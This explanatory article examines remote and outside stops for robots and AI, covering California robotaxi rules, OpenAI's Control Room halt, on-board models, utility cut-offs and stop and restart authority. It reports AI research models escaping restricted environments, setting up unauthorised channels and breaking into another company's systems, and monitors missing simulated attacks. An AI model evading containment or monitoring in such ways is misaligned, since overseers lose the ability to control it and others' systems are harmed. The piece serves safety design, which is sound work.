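The room with the remote stop needs a door that the robots can't open, and its cables shouldn't run where a robot could damage them. The room must also be staffed. A person working alone at night, who already gets little protection from a second button, may call the room and get no answer.

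### What California requires of robotaxi companies

Robotaxis are the most developed case of an outside stop, because their operators already have remote staff and a data link to every car. In the San Francisco power cut, those staff were hard to reach. California had passed a law on this in 2024, Assembly Bill 1777, but its requirements weren't yet in effect.

They are now. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted matching rules in April 2026, and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, as Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* confirms. The law, in the text published by FindLaw, gives emergency officials four ways to deal with a driverless car:

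- They can phone the company, which must answer within 30 seconds with a remote operator who knows the situation of its cars.
- They can reach an operator, also within 30 seconds, through a voice device on the car.
- Police and firefighters can use the car's manual override, if it has one.
- They can send the company a message identifying an area, and within two minutes it must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area.

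The first three can stop a car. The remote operator must be able to immobilise it, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs. Being able to move it is just as important, because many of the cars that delayed crews in San Francisco had already stopped.

The area message only redirects cars. Its two-minute limit is for the company to send the instruction, not for the cars to leave. At 25 miles an hour, a car covers about 0.8 miles in two minutes, so it could drive into the area and out again before the instruction reached it. A car with a flat battery can't leave, as happened to some of the Waymo taxis stranded on 4 July, three days after the rules took effect.

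California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), makes the area message sound stricter than the legal text does. According to the announcement, cars already inside the area must leave, no others may enter, and violations can lead to restrictions on the company's permit. The legal text requires the company to issue the direction to leave or stay out. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department changed its draft after commenters objected that it went further than the law.

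Except when using the override, an official with the knowledge and authority to order a stop depends on the company to carry it out, so the arrangement fails if nobody at the company answers the call. The law's deadline applies even on busy nights, but it doesn't ensure that the company has enough staff when every fire crew in a city calls at once.

The law exempts commercial vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more from the requirements for a voice device and access to an override, but their makers must still answer the emergency line and respond to area messages.

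A lost connection doesn't necessarily stop a robotaxi either. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to monitor the link continuously over a redundant network and to describe what the car will do if the link fails, but it doesn't require an automatic stop. Omitting that requirement is defensible on public roads, where a phone-network failure could otherwise halt hundreds of cars in traffic.

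If the department finds an imminent hazard, it can also immediately suspend a company's permit, reduce the number of cars, limit where and when they run, or require a person on board. In less urgent cases, it must give 30 days' written notice before a suspension. These powers suit a fleet with a recurring fault, but they can't help someone standing in front of a car, and they rely on the company to obey.

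None of these rules covers a delivery robot inside a warehouse. A site could still ask for similar terms in its contract with the fleet operator, including a phone line answered within 30 seconds and the ability to move a robot as well as stop it. These terms wouldn't protect the site from an operator who had ordered the robot to block the panel.

### Stopping the model instead of the body

A language model that steers a robot may run in a data centre. The company operating the model can then stop its commands without touching the robot.

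OpenAI has built a central halt of this kind for its research, although not for robots. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that can end a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment, and the job's program obtains an identification number from Control Room.
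2. Whenever the program needs output from a model, it sends that number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has authorisation.
4. If a researcher or a monitoring system has stopped the job, the engine refuses to produce any more output.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the system stores authorisations temporarily to help it handle many requests. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. If Control Room fails, the engine rejects every request, so the model needs permission to run.

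The design has a clear advantage over sending a job a stop command, because it works even if the job doesn't respond to commands. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the surrounding program may keep running but receives no further output from the model. CIOL also reports that OpenAI hasn't published how often it has used Control Room or how many false alerts have stopped a job.

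Even in 35 seconds, a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second could travel about 52 metres across a warehouse floor, and those seconds count only from when someone decides to stop it. In September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, one of its research models found a way to reach an external chatbot from its restricted training environment. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, monitoring detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but staff shut the run down only about two and a half hours later. The delay came after the alert, because the run hadn't stopped automatically as expected and people were unsure whether it should have been stopped.

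Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI requires responders to such alerts to pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. That is too long for someone trapped by a robot, but the principle is good because a responder who is still undecided must stop the machine. A site could use the same rule with a limit of a few seconds.

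An AI company may also never learn that anything is wrong. Axios describes a test of Anthropic's automated monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, each tried ten times. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks on every try and caught only eight every time. The attacks were specially designed and didn't involve robots, so the numbers don't apply to a warehouse, but the misses are a reason to give workers a way to call the company directly.

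Control Room covers only OpenAI's research systems. Raj reports that the company has separate ways to take down the models it serves to customers. A remote stop for a robot steered by one of those models would depend on these separate methods.

### What the robot does when its model goes silent

Stopping a model's output doesn't always stop the robot. What the robot does next depends on the kind of commands the model was sending and how the robot's own software responds when those commands end.

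| What the remote model provides | What the robot does when the model goes silent |
|---|---|
| A speed that expires after a fraction of a second | Stops almost at once |
| A speed that applies until the next command | Keeps moving until another safeguard stops it |
| A destination | Finishes the trip and waits there |
| Advice to a second model on board | Carries on under the second model |

If the model's last command was to go and stand at the breaker, the robot goes there and stays. It is easier to get around because it can no longer follow a person from side to side, though this would make little difference in a narrow doorway.

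Stopping the commands to a two-legged robot is gentler than cutting its power. In the switching experiment by Liu and colleagues, the G1 used its own software to balance while a person directed only its arms. A robot built this way can stay standing when it loses its remote model. It might also keep its hand closed around whatever it was holding, including someone's arm, so its software needs to release the grip safely when commands stop.

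The developer can't remotely stop a model that runs on the robot's own computer, because the robot doesn't send requests to a data centre where the developer could refuse them. The developer can withhold updates, but the copy on the robot keeps working. If the model is openly available, the site may have no developer to call. Robot makers have good reasons to put at least a small model on board, because a robot that freezes whenever its connection drops isn't very useful.

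Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, for AI chips that run only with a valid operating licence. Such chips would bring on-board models back under outside control. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says that they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate. If a robot's chip checked its licence once a day, an outside party could retire a dangerous model, but the check would be far too slow for an emergency.

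### When there is no single plug

Axios reports a more general objection, that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so "there's no single plug to pull." Switching off one server can leave the system running on the others.

Control Room partly addresses this, because the number of computers running a model doesn't matter if every request has to pass the same check. But the check works only on machines that use it. CIOL reports that in July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal security tests got round the restrictions isolating them from the internet, set up unauthorised communication channels and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. An AI that obtained computing power elsewhere would no longer need its developer's permission. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's response, which includes training frontier models without live internet access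 and having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

The objection is weaker for a robot's body. The AI may run in five data centres, but its commands still have to reach one machine in one building, usually through a radio link. A site that controls the link can cut it for its own robots without finding any of the servers. Cutting the link won't stop a robot that has another connection, such as a mobile phone modem, or that can keep operating with an on-board model. It also doesn't stop the same AI's robots at other sites.

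Another approach is to withdraw the agent's access to what it needs. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which blocks an AI agent's credentials. An operator can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. In a warehouse, a similar system might revoke a robot's access to automatic doors, lifts and chargers. That could confine the robot, but it wouldn't move it away from a panel it was already blocking.

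### Cutting the supply from outside

The next switch upstream of the building's main disconnect belongs to the electricity utility. If a robot is guarding the disconnect, the utility can open the feeder, the line that supplies the district, without sending anyone into the building. This would stop the welding arm, which runs on mains power.

Cutting the power would also shut down the lighting and ventilation, and neighbours would lose power too, possibly including a hospital or someone using medical equipment at home. Workers would have to get away from a mobile robot by whatever emergency lighting they had, while a robot with a laser scanner could still detect them in the dark. The robot's battery would keep it moving, perhaps for hours. A standby generator might start automatically and restore power to the circuits the caller wanted off.

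A caller also cannot expect the utility to act in seconds. In the utility manuals that Liu and colleagues cite, system operators issue the orders to open and close switches. The worker at the switch carries a written programme, checks the nameplate and location, rechecks the sequence, operates the device and confirms that it has moved. These steps protect people from switching the wrong line, so skipping them in an emergency could cause another emergency.

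Robots also work near some of the utility's switches. Liu and colleagues cite a 2020 report by CIGRE, an international association of electricity specialists, that counted more than 1,000 outdoor patrol robots working in substations worldwide. Most such robots only inspect equipment, but the report also describes one with an arm that can operate a disconnect switch under remote control. In a more recent study, a robot attached or removed grounding rods in 19 of 20 trials.

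The risk of robots keeping a utility from cutting power is modest for now. A warehouse robot cannot obstruct a substation across town, and the robots there are unlikely to have the same fault at the same time, though that could change if one model controlled the robots at both sites. For most sites, asking the utility to cut power is a useful last resort when a fixed machine is running out of control and people can wait several minutes, but it is a poor way to stop a battery-powered robot.

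### The price of a distant stop

A person far from the machine reacts more slowly and knows less about the scene, which makes false alarms harder to recognise. False alarms also disrupt more work when one stop halts many machines. Suppose a fleet operator serves 500 sites and each raises one false alarm a year. Each site has one needless stoppage a year if an alarm stops only that site's robots, but 500, or more than one a day, if every alarm stops the whole fleet. The operator should therefore be able to halt a single robot or site, and should reserve the fleet-wide stop for faults that the whole fleet might share.

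Whoever holds the stop can also misuse it. An operator might halt a customer's robots during a dispute over a bill, and a thief with the operator's password might demand money to restart them. The damage could be worse if the password also allowed the thief to drive the robots. California requires robotaxi companies to certify that their cars meet industry standards for defending against false control commands. A warehouse could go further and use separate codes for stopping robots and moving them, so that a thief who stole only the stopping code couldn't drive them.

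One party can also halt everything by accident. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage* describes a December 2024 change to OpenAI's internal monitoring that, within four minutes, began to overload the systems that manage the company's computers. ChatGPT, the video service Sora and the interface that other companies' software uses were degraded or unavailable from 3:16 p.m. to 7:38 p.m. Robots that depended on such a service could all have stopped at once, some of them in front of panels and exits. Refusing by default, as Control Room does, has the same effect when the checking system fails. In research, this mostly wastes computing time, but a factory needs a plan for where the robots come to rest.

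### Who may stop and who may restart

A site could give the outside stop to one person, or to several who can each use it alone. If each holder is reachable 80% of the time, a call for help to a single holder fails 20% of the time. With three holders whose absences are unrelated, all three are unreachable less than 1% of the time. If all three had to agree before stopping the machine, they could do so only 51% of the time, and any one of them could prevent a stop by refusing.

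Restarting is different because a mistake could set the machine moving again with someone still inside it. Requiring all three holders to agree makes that less likely, but all three would be available only 51% of the time. At least two would be available 90% of the time, so requiring any two to agree would make a restart possible more often. ISO's first edition applied much the same logic to wired buttons, requiring every pressed button to be reset before a restart.

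These figures assume the holders fail independently. Three people on the same phone network may be unreachable in the same power cut, and three managers in the same company may be under the same pressure to keep production going. A better choice would be a shift supervisor, a remote operator and someone from outside the company. More holders mean more false alarms and more people who could abuse the stop.

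California considered two ways of reopening closed areas to robotaxis. Under the draft from California DMV (2025), an area would have stayed closed to driverless cars until the public agency that closed it authorised travel to resume. Under the final rules, an official sets the closure's duration at the start and can extend it. The draft was closer to a latching emergency stop. Under the final rules, companies don't have to wait for an official who has forgotten to reopen a street, but a closure can lapse while a busy fire crew is still working.

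When the department suspends a permit, it decides when the cars may return. The company must first describe how it has dealt with the problem. Once the department is satisfied, it must lift the suspension, which limits its power to keep a fleet off the road indefinitely.

A factory could combine these ideas by letting any holder stop the machine alone but requiring two people to agree to a restart, one who had checked the scene and one who was somewhere else. The person at the scene can see whether anyone is still trapped, and the one outside is harder for a robot or an impatient manager to pressure. An outside holder who refused would have to give a reason within a set time, and someone not involved in the dispute would decide.
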